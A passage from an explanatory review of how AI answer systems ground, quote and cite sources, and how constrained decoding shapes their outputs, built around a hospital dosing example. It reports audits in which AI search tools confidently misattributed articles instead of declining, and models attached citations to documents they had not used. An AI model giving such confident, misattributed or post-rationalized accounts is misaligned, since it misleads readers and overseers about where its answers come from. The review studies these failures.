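The study's age affects its numbers more than its definitions. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably write smoother quoted answers and cite their rewordings more accurately. But even a better model can't quote the number 2,000 from documents that don't contain it. The raters were also crowd workers, whereas a pharmacist might halve a dose in her head faster than she could check a paraphrase. The study timed people who had to check the answers, but in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization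 of References* (2026), users of chat systems hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time.

### Looking faithful by copying

Research on summarization found a similar trade-off before chatbots were common. Researchers in that field call a summary faithful if it is grounded in its source, and abstractive if it uses new wording. *FEQA* (2020) reported that models made factual errors more often as they wrote more abstractive sentences.

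Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tested this by making the same model copy more or less. Whenever a summary copied a run of n words from the article, they multiplied its probability by

2^(−n²/h²),

where a smaller h punishes copying more. With h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability and a run of eight cuts it to a sixteenth, while two separate runs of four cut it only to a quarter. The penalty therefore falls mainly on long copied passages. They also used the inverse as a reward for copying.

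On one collection of news articles, human judges found 94.8% of the sampled summary sentences factually consistent with the source when the model copied most, and 76.7% when it copied least. On a collection where each summary covers several articles, the figures were 82.2% and 53.5%. Rewording was riskier when the model had to combine sources, which is when readers most want rewording.

A system can therefore look more faithful just by copying more. To separate faithfulness from copying, *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) trained four versions of a summarizer on examples with different amounts of copying and did nothing else to make them faithful. On a headline-writing task, people judged the results as follows.

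| Version | Words taken from the source | Judged faithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These points form a curve that shows how much copying alone can raise faithfulness. A method counts as an improvement only if its score lies above the curve. The ordinary summarizer took 76.1% of its words from the source and scored 83.3% for faithfulness. Loss Truncation, an existing method for improving faithfulness, raised the score to 87.2% but also raised copying to 79.6%. A straight line between the two nearest points on the curve gives about 87.8% at that level of copying, so the apparent 3.9-point gain was no larger than copying more would have produced.

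The trade-off can be improved, however. Ladhak and colleagues also built a selector that took the summaries from the four versions and chose the most reworded one that an automatic checker accepted as faithful. It scored 84.2% for faithfulness with 64.6% of words copied, while the curve gives about 82% at that level of copying. The selector was also more faithful than the ordinary summarizer and copied less.

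A hospital comparing two products should apply the same test. If one product gets a better grounding score, the hospital should also check how much of its text is copied, because the higher score may simply reflect more quotation. *Not too long do read* (2025) gives another reason to check, since it found that language models reuse the source's wording more than human researchers do in very short summaries of scientific papers.

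### Newer studies of the trade-off

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find the same pattern, though the loss of readability looks smaller. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared six models' answers to 839 questions with supplied documents and found that models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. They then tried several ways to increase copying. The strictest selects relevant sentences and puts them in a sensible order. A looser one has the model write an answer, review it for copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency, and revise it until it copies enough.

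With DeepSeek-V3, a large model from 2025, the strict method averaged 91.0 on two automatic measures of faithfulness and the looser one 88.9, compared with 74.6 for an ordinary answer with citations. The looser method produced the most fluent text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 26, against 40 for the reordered sentences and 31 for the ordinary answer. Allowing a little rewriting thus restored fluency and only slightly lowered the faithfulness scores. But Ladhak and colleagues had found that such automatic measures rise with copying, so both methods' lead over the ordinary answer may partly reflect copying rather than greater faithfulness.

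*BLooP* (2026) describes a summarization method that nudges a model towards pairs of words found in the source. Its summaries used less new wording and were more faithful, and human raters found them just as readable.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have not removed the trade-off between a summary's quality and its grounding in the source. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) compared eight reasoning strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets. Asking a model to reason explicitly often improved the quality of its summaries but could weaken their grounding, while the reasoning models tended to produce better-grounded summaries of lower quality. Letting the reasoning models reason for longer did not reliably help and sometimes made their summaries less consistent with the source.

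Other work tries to make reworded text quicker to check. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) has the model choose short source passages before it writes each sentence, and reports that this cut fact-checking time by almost 50%. *LAQuer* (2025) lets a reader select a phrase in an answer and ask for its source. She then has much less to read, but the method needs many extra model calls and still works poorly on facts that the answer has taken out of their original context. For the dosing question, either approach could attach the two relevant sentences to "2,000 mg", giving the reader most of the benefit of quotation while still stating the conclusion.

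### Making sure a quotation is exact

Models asked to quote a source do not always copy it exactly. Signé, Moreno and colleagues told three small open models to put evidence from the source in brackets (*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). Between 37% and 96% of the bracketed passages appeared word for word in the source, depending on the model and the questions. In one case, the source described a test "open to anyone" and the model's quotation read "anyone in the general public". Larger models probably misquote less, but readers still have to check quotations against the source to find the wrong ones.

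The simplest remedy is string matching, which searches the documents for each quotation in the finished answer. The search has to ignore differences in line breaks and spacing, or it will reject accurate quotations. If it also ignores punctuation, it may accept "15 mg" as a quotation of "1.5 mg".

Signé and colleagues instead use constrained decoding. After an opening bracket, the model can only continue a passage from the documents or close the bracket. For instance, if the documents contain "halve the maximum adult" but not "halve the maximum daily", the model can follow "halve the maximum" with "adult" but not "daily". Once the bracket closes, the model writes freely again.

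With this rule, 98% to 100% of the quotations were exact. The exceptions seem to have occurred when the model produced the bracket and the first letter of the quotation as a single token, which kept the rule from taking effect. String matching afterwards would catch these. On a set of medical questions with long documents, the rule increased the time per answer from 1.6–2.5 seconds to 6.0–6.6 seconds. Automatic scores for fluency barely changed on average.

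The guarantee covers a quotation's wording, but the model still chooses what to quote. With Qwen3, one of the three models, 33% of quotations exactly matched the expected answer both with and without the rule. NEST, an older method that copies passages mainly to save time, produced fragments with Qwen3 that were verbatim 99% of the time, but only 5% matched the expected answer. When asked how many planes had flown in breach of safety rules, it answered 11 instead of 117, and the digit it had copied was in the source. An operator should therefore set a minimum length for quotations, preferably a full sentence.

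A system can also return only quoted passages, with no free text. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for research papers and calls it hallucination-free. That is a fair description of its wording, but choosing the passages was much harder. On 100 pairs of a query and a section of text, the best model reached an F1 score of 53.6 out of 100 for picking the same words as human annotators, and the best general language model reached 48.7. Part of the difficulty is that the amount of text worth keeping varies widely. For a single query, the annotators kept one sentence of 92 characters from a section of 4,700, and three quarters of another section.

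### What an exact quotation still permits

Sentences quoted exactly can still mislead when taken out of context. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) asked people to examine 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems had made only by copying text from the articles. At least one problem was found in 30% of the summaries. One article said that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, then that climbers leave their trash behind, and then that "That's why" an Indian army team plans to collect waste. The summary left out the sentence about trash, so the team seemed to be going because most climbers fail.

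At most 5% of the summaries contained a false reference or connection like this one. In the milder and more common problems, a word such as "he" or "but" appeared without the sentence that explained it, or the selection gave a wrong impression. These systems predate current language models, which should choose better, but the pattern of problems is still useful. Taking the first three sentences of the article, which keeps them in context, caused the fewest problems. The two systems that picked the sentences or fragments closest to a human-written summary caused the most, so sentences that are well chosen individually may still lose their context when combined.

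Worledge and colleagues found far fewer failures of this kind, 3 in 1,383 citations, but they checked only whether the source supported some claim in the sentence. One failure concerned the right to property in India. The model had quoted a statement word for word from a web page, where it appeared as one of the statements in a multiple-choice question, not as a fact.

Selective quotation is a greater danger for the hospital. Suppose one sentence in the file gave the maximum as 4,000 mg a day, or half that in kidney impairment. Signé and colleagues' rule lets the model close the bracket at any point, so it could end the quotation at "4,000 mg a day". String matching would accept this too. Requiring full sentences would prevent this omission, but not one where the exception is in the next sentence or another document.

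The hospital could show the paragraph around each quotation, which would help readers see its context and any exceptions nearby. It could also quote the most important claims and reword the rest, as Worledge and colleagues suggest. The pharmacist would then see "2,000 mg a day" with the two full sentences quoted beneath it. A program can check that both sentences match the source exactly, and she can check the halving in a second or two.

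## Whether citations support the claims they accompany

Most products that show their sources put a link or a number after a sentence and leave the reader to find the relevant passage in the source. The pharmacist can see which document to open, but that document may not support the claim.

### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two scores for how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of the answer's sentences that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. They judge support by applying Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test to the cited pages. Every sentence about the outside world counts towards recall, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to some readers may be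 new to others.

Suppose the hospital's model answers the dosing question in four sentences. Document A gives the adult maximum and document B gives the halving rule.

| Sentence | Citations | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The adult maximum is 4,000 mg a day. | A | Full |
| In kidney impairment the maximum is half of 4,000 mg, or 2,000 mg a day. | A, B | Partial from each, full from both together |
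| The kidneys clear most of the drug. | B | None, since B doesn't mention clearance |
| Kidney impairment is more common in older patients. | None | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Precision is

(F + P) / N,

where N is the number of citations, F is the number that fully support their sentence, and P is the number of partly supporting citations that count. A partly supporting citation counts only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Here F = 1, P = 2 and N = 4, so precision is 75%.

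Either score alone is misleading. If the model cited both documents after every sentence, recall would stay at 50% but precision would fall to 3/8, or 37.5%. If its only citation were to A, after the first sentence, precision would rise to 100% but recall would fall to 25%.

An answer can score well on both measures and still lack a citation for the fact that the user asked about. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer to a question about how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months". If the hospital's second document is missing, the reply "The adult maximum is 4,000 mg a day", with a citation to A, scores 100% on both measures.

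Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses an automatic judge that accepts a citation if it supports some key points of the statement. That judge could accept A as a citation for "The maximum in kidney impairment is 4,000 mg a day", because A gives a maximum of 4,000 mg. A careful judge following Liu and colleagues' rule would have good reason to reject it, because A doesn't mention kidneys.

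### Fabricated, unsupported and unused citations

Citations can fail in different ways, and each needs a different remedy. A citation is fabricated if the source doesn't exist, unsupported if the source exists but doesn't back the claim, and unused if the source backs the claim but played no part in producing it.

Fabrication is the easiest citation error to catch. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by leading models and research agents are fabricated. It adds that tests of whether sources support claims usually assume that the sources exist, and so overestimate reliability. A program can find many fabrications by following the links. In a documents-only mode, it can also reject any citation to a document that was not in the context.

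A program that checks only whether a cited source exists would pass a real source on the wrong subject. *BizSage* (2026), which describes a system for business research, reports that a competing system, InternAgent-1.5, produced only five fabricated citations, but that about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. To catch these, a person or another model has to compare the claim with the source.

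Comparing a statement with the document it cites doesn't show whether the model used that document. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement and causally affected it. Suppose a model knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes this, and then finds a document that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, a failure they call post-rationalization.

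To look for it, the researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model first answered questions from real users, with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that had carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support any claim, so they took a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model was matching words.

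The phrase reappeared in the new answer in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, the model cited the doctored document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The abstract overstates this result by describing it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The researchers had altered those documents to attract a citation, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary documents. The test also concerns how the model placed its citations, and doesn't establish that the answer came from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested that more directly in an experiment with altered values, though in other models.

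A model may answer from memory and then find a matching page to cite. If the pharmacist opens that page and finds the dose there, she has what she needs. The hospital has more reason to worry, because after it updates the file, the model may keep giving the old dose while citing the new page.

### When the system chooses its sources

In many systems the model writes citations as it answers. *C²-Cite* (2026), which presents a training method for this approach, notes that it needs only one pass but depends on the model handling the citation format correctly. These citations may reflect what the model used, but they are not guaranteed to.

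Other systems write the answer first, then use a search or matching program to attach sources. Wallat and colleagues regard these citations as unfaithful by design, because the program looks for support after the answer exists. That seems too sweeping. *C²-Cite* describes programs that trace a finished answer back to its sources through signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns. These programs could in principle recover what the model used, though they require a second stage of computation. An ordinary matcher might be enough for a reader who cares only about support, provided it works well. In Worledge and colleagues' study, the matcher's citations fully supported fewer than half of the sentences.

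*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets and found a consistent trade-off between coverage (how much of an answer has citations) and the correctness of those citations. Retrieval was the main influence on citation quality in both approaches, so a hospital with poor citations should probably look at its search before it changes how the model cites.

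A system can also choose its sources before it writes. Cohere's template for Command R+ has the model predict which documents are relevant, choose which ones to cite, write an answer without citations, and then rewrite it with them. Wallat and colleagues used this template, and the model still cited doctored documents. One likely reason is that it attached citations to phrases only in the last step. *Attribute First, then Generate* links the text more closely to its sources by selecting short passages before writing each sentence, though the model could still add something from memory.

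### What vendors promise about citations

Providers of citation features usually make their firmest promises about the links. LexisNexis, which sells legal databases, advertised its research assistant Lexis+ AI as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that this can be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real legal documents. The claim would also be true of a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every answer. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case by another judge.

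Google makes a looser promise for AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, quote Google's description of them as "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". This describes an aim and does not guarantee that each claim follows from the page linked beside it. Even "top" is debatable, since 29.8% of the websites the overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

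### Legal tools limited to a closed collection

Legal tools come closest to a strict mode among the deployed products that researchers have audited, because they retrieve from their vendors' own databases. Thomson Reuters claimed that one of them, Ask Practical Law AI, returns information only from a collection that its lawyers write and curate. Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 preregistered questions to three such tools, then graded the answers by hand. The questions included bar exam problems, questions about recent changes in the law and questions with a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or left out citations for key claims.

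| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the most discouraging. Ask Practical Law AI had the narrowest collection and gave incomplete answers far more often than the others, yet almost half of its full answers were wrong or wrongly cited. Magesh and colleagues found that the answers of the two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's and Practical Law's, were not significantly more trustworthy than those of GPT-4, which had no documents. These figures mix false statements with bad citations, so they don't measure citation precision. They also describe products from 2024. LexisNexis has since released a new version, and current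 models probably read cases better.

The errors would be hard to spot without opening the case. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. U.S.* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. In another answer, it presented a company's announcement as a ruling because the court's opinion had described the announcement. Both links worked, and both cited cases were on the right subject.

Filtering citations can make claims harder to check. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations in a second pass and suppressed any case that Westlaw's database marked as bad law. If so, the filter left the false claim in place and removed the citation that could have led readers to discover the case was overruled. An operator that blocks a source should also block the sentences that depend on it.

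### Audits of ordinary search

The other large audits tested ordinary search products, with no strict setting. Liu and colleagues ran the first of these in early 2023, sending 1,450 queries to each of four search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Raters found the engines with more accurate citations less useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that those engines copied more from their sources, which made the sentences easy to support but not always relevant. A comparison of four engines is weak evidence at most, but it fits the trade-off between quotation and usefulness.

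In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of an excerpt. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the researchers gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies, and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered.

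This was a harsh test and an unusual task. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, and the researchers ran each query only once. But most of the tools guessed when they could not reach an article, and they should have declined to name a source.

Later that year, in a study covering 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists judge more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue and about a third had serious problems with sourcing. According to the full report, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant. Sourcing issues include missing and misleading attributions, so these figures are not comparable with Liu and colleagues' scores.

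Two audits from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews and reported very different numbers. Xu and colleagues collected overviews for trending searches in March and April and split them into 98,020 short claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these claims. They contradicted 4.1%, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address the other 7.0%.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions in September. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

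The gap between the two studies doesn't show that the overviews got four times worse over the summer. The health questions were long, averaging 44 words, and many were complex. The two teams also divided the answers differently and used different automatic judges. Agnoli and colleagues' judge was fairly strict, and they corrected their estimate for its errors. The gap is probably best read as a warning that the error rate for everyday searches is a poor guide to the rate for medical ones. More worryingly for a hospital, 17.6% of the overviews for high-risk questions had no citations, against 6.4% for low-risk ones.

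Citing better sources might not make the citations support the claims any better. Xu and colleagues found that a website's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claims it was cited for. Agnoli and colleagues found that an overview's accuracy, judged against criteria written by physicians, was unrelated to how well its citations supported it.

None of these audits compares the same product with a strict setting on and off, so they can't show how much the setting would improve its citations. The legal study shows only that, in 2024, using a closed collection was not enough to ensure that citations supported the claims they accompanied.

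### Whether readers check

Citations also affect readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw pages that a web search had found for the answer, while others saw random pages from earlier participants' questions. The researchers counted moving the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address, as a check. Even by that generous measure, participants checked only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%.

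Citations raised trust by about 0.39 points, and five citations raised it no more than one did. The gain was about 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. The abstract says without qualification that random citations raise trust, but they seem to have raised it by only about 0.13 points. When participants had checked the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Participants also trusted the answers they checked less than the others, but this may be because readers with doubts check more.

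More recent figures suggest that people still seldom look at cited sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported, but it fits the low rates of hovering and clicking in the research on references described earlier. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Those clicks were not on citations, but the result suggests that people given a ready-made answer open fewer sources of any kind.

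A citation rule can therefore make a product seem safer without making it safer. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 answers have a citation that does not support the dose, and pharmacists check one answer in ten at random. Even if they notice every error in the answers they check, they will miss about 90 of the 100. If the citations also make them more trusting, the hospital may be worse off than with uncited answers that everyone treats with suspicion.

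The hospital could have a program check all 1,000 before anyone sees them, using the kind of groundedness check that some vendors already sell. Its errors might resemble those of Agnoli and colleagues' judge, which disagreed with people on 19 of the 100 statements that both checked. In 16 of those 19, the judge rejected a statement that the people accepted. A hospital would prefer wrong rejections, which lead to a phone call, to wrong acceptances, which could harm a patient.

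It could also make human checks easier. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence, show contradictions between sources, and keep the effort of verification low. Quoting the two source sentences beneath the dose would let the pharmacist check it with little effort. For the few drugs where a wrong maximum could kill, the hospital could also require her to confirm that she has read both sentences before the system lets her use the dose.

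## Constrained decoding

To hold back a dose until the pharmacist has read the sources, the hospital's software first has to find the dose in the reply. This is easiest when the reply follows a fixed format, usually JSON, in which each value has a label, such as "max_mg": 2000. Constrained decoding enforces the format by blocking every token that would break it. But it guarantees very little about the number itself and can change which number the model gives.

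### From a rule to a list of allowed tokens

The operator first writes a rule, which may be a grammar (formal rules for building valid strings), a schema (the fields of the output and the type of value each may hold) or a list of permitted answers. A parser then reads the unfinished output and returns the tokens that may come next, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step called masking, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. It then samples a token as usual, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete.

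Suppose the dose field accepts only an integer, and treat each answer as one token. The probabilities before masking are invented.

| Next token | Both documents | After masking | Second document missing | After masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 72% | 90% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 4000 | 8% | 10% | 35% | 87.5% |
| "unknown" | 20% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

When the model has both documents, masking works as the hospital wants. When the second document is missing, the model would usually decline to answer without masking. In most of those cases, masking makes it answer 4000, double the safe dose of 2000, and the parser accepts the answer because it is a valid integer.

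*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a case of a wrong value in a valid field. A small model had to turn requests into calendar entries, with the meeting length given as an integer of at least 1. When asked for a 30-minute meeting, it produced a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

Masking guarantees a valid format only for outputs that finish. In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), adding masking to a prompt that already asked for a format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Some of the remaining outputs were probably invalid because they hit the length limit before the last bracket.

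Tokens also don't correspond one-to-one with the symbols in a grammar. A single token may contain a quotation mark, a colon and a space, and a program that only handles these separately pushes the model towards tokens it would rarely produce. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that this mismatch can lower accuracy significantly, and proposes a method that enforces the grammar while interfering with the model's output as little as possible.

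Like context-aware decoding, masking requires access to the model's token probabilities, so users of a hosted model can apply it only if the vendor supports it. Among the vendors Lee and colleagues tested, only OpenAI could enforce formats other than JSON.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

A mask blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, but it does not account for how likely the model is to continue validly after the tokens it allows. The field accepts only a number, so the model must stop after giving one. Suppose the model tends to output the general maximum first and then halve it. It begins with "4,000" with probability 0.9 and with "2,000" with probability 0.1. After "4,000" it stops with probability only 0.01, because it nearly always adds that kidney impairment halves the dose. After "2,000" it stops with probability 0.9.

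Without a mask, the model produces the bare answer "4,000" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "2,000" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so 4,000 makes up 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of valid outputs. With a mask, the model still begins with "4,000" 90% of the time, since both numbers are allowed. The mask then forces it to stop by raising the probability of stopping from 0.01 to 1.

| Method | 2,000 | 4,000 | Invalid output |
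| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mask | 9% | 0.9% | 90.1% |
| Mask | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Model's own probabilities, valid outputs only | 91% | 9% | 0% |

In effect, the mask cuts the model off in mid-sentence and treats what it has written so far as its answer.

One exact remedy is rejection sampling, in which a program lets the model write freely, discards invalid outputs and tries again. This gives the last row of the table but takes about ten attempts per answer. A hospital might accept that for a single dose field, but if a long output nearly always breaks the rule somewhere, the program could need too many attempts to be practical.

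Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the distortion in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and without a mask it complied about 90% of the time. They then used a mask to enforce a grammar that accepts any five-digit string starting with 1, but only one starting with 0, which is 00000. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to produce 00000. Only 30% of the masked strings ended in 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect for a model with no preference among strings. The grammar allows 17 strings, so each should appear 1/17 of the time, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

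### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues call their goal grammar-aligned decoding. Every output must obey the grammar, and valid outputs must keep the relative probabilities that the model gave them. To achieve this, a program has to weight each possible next token by what may follow it. Let g be the probability that the model, writing freely from that point on, would end up with a valid output. The correct probability of a token is then proportional to

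(model's probability of the token) × g.

Masking replaces g with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is. In the dosing example, g is 0.01 after "4,000" and 0.9 after "2,000", and multiplying these values by the first-token probabilities gives back 0.009 and 0.09.

Computing g exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, so Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from previous outputs. It starts as ordinary masking, with g set to 1. After each output, it lowers its estimates according to how much probability the forbidden tokens had at each step. If the first output is "4,000", the estimate of g there falls to 0.01. On the second attempt, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for "4,000" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "2,000", so the probability of "4,000" drops from 90% to about 8%. Once the algorithm has also generated "2,000",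 that probability reaches the correct 9%.

Park and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the right values, but real grammars have far more branches than this one. They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 small programming problems and 6 sentence-parsing problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each. On the programming problems, the method came closer than masking to the model's own probabilities, though on some it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. The effect on correctness was mixed. On one problem the method returned a correct program 1,588 times and masking did so 12 times, while on another the method was correct 69 times and masking 363 times.

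The pharmacist wants one answer to one query, but ASAp's first answer is no better than one from ordinary masking. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), which proposes another way of sampling, notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *GrammarRL* (2026) addresses the distortion during training instead. The model writes under the grammar and receives a reward for each complete output, so it can learn to avoid openings that lead to bad endings. Correcting the distortion still wouldn't fix the model's own errors, because the target is based on the model's own probabilities.

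### The dispute over lost reasoning

Developers also had a practical worry that forcing a model to write JSON would make it reason less well. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this systematically, in *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They compared free text with a vendor's JSON mode, a written instruction to use a format, and a free answer that the model converted to the format afterwards. They tested five models of the time on reasoning and classification tasks, with nine variants of each prompt.

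On reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo's losses were large. It solved 76.0% of a set of school maths problems in free text but 49.3% when the instruction specified JSON fields, even though nearly all of its outputs were readable. The conversion method lost almost no accuracy. On a task that asks for the last letters of four names, all of GPT-3.5's JSON-mode replies put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. The differences were much smaller for GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, under a strictly enforced schema. It scored 91.7% on the maths problems with the schema and 94.6% in free text, and did slightly better with the schema on the last-letters task.

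Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the comparison was unfair. Kurt has an interest in the result because he works for .txt, which develops structured-output software, but the objection is easy to verify. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With a better prompt, used in both conditions, Llama 3 8B scored 73% on the last letters without a mask and 77% with one. Kurt also rescored the recorded free-text answers from one of the original runs. Of these, 35% counted as correct with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. The score for the same answers therefore varied by 26 points depending on how they were extracted.

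Theory gives a better reason to expect a loss. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) considers rules that allow only a fixed, finite set of answers, such as yes or no, with no intermediate steps. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and such a rule allows it only a few tokens. *CRANE* proves that under these rules a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that covers what circuits of a fixed depth can compute. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed network is widely believed to lie outside this class. If so, no model under such a rule can answer that question correctly for networks of every size. A model that may write out intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation, at about one step per token.

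The theorem is about whether a model can reason before it answers, so masking matters only if it prevents that reasoning. A model that answered yes or no immediately without a mask would face the same limit. Banerjee and colleagues' own experiments fit this reading. They gave nine models maths problems with letters in place of numbers and asked for a formula. Average accuracy was 27% for direct answers without a mask, 28% for direct answers with one, and 32% when the models reasoned first.

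Constrained decoding may harm very small models more. Ray tested three models with under 3 billion parameters on arithmetic, logic and similar puzzles, in 15,000 runs, and compared a prompt that asks for JSON with a mask that allows only an answer field.

| Measure | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, even if the format is broken | 19.7% | 11.0% |
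| Right answer in a valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The 8.7-point loss shrinks to 1 point if broken outputs count as failures, as they would for software that can't read them. The last row should worry a hospital more, because broken outputs alert the operator, and the mask replaced nearly all of them with wrong answers that look fine. In the calendar test, with one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 requests, every entry was valid in both conditions, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 were wrong only in their duration.

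Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking for JSON or one of three other formats lowered accuracy on maths, science and logic by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. They extracted answers from broken outputs wherever they could, so unreadable outputs don't fully explain the loss. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise finds that the same prompt can be harmless for a strong model and very harmful for a weak one. Masking can still go badly wrong in a new model. GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well, but its maths score fell by 59 points under an enforced XML format because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to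 solve by algebraic constraints."

### A theorem and its premises

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argued that masking does not cause the losses at all. They blame unequal prompts and formats, and offer a proof that masking cannot lower accuracy under fair conditions. Suppose the correct answer has T tokens, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step along it. Masking divides by Z at each step, so

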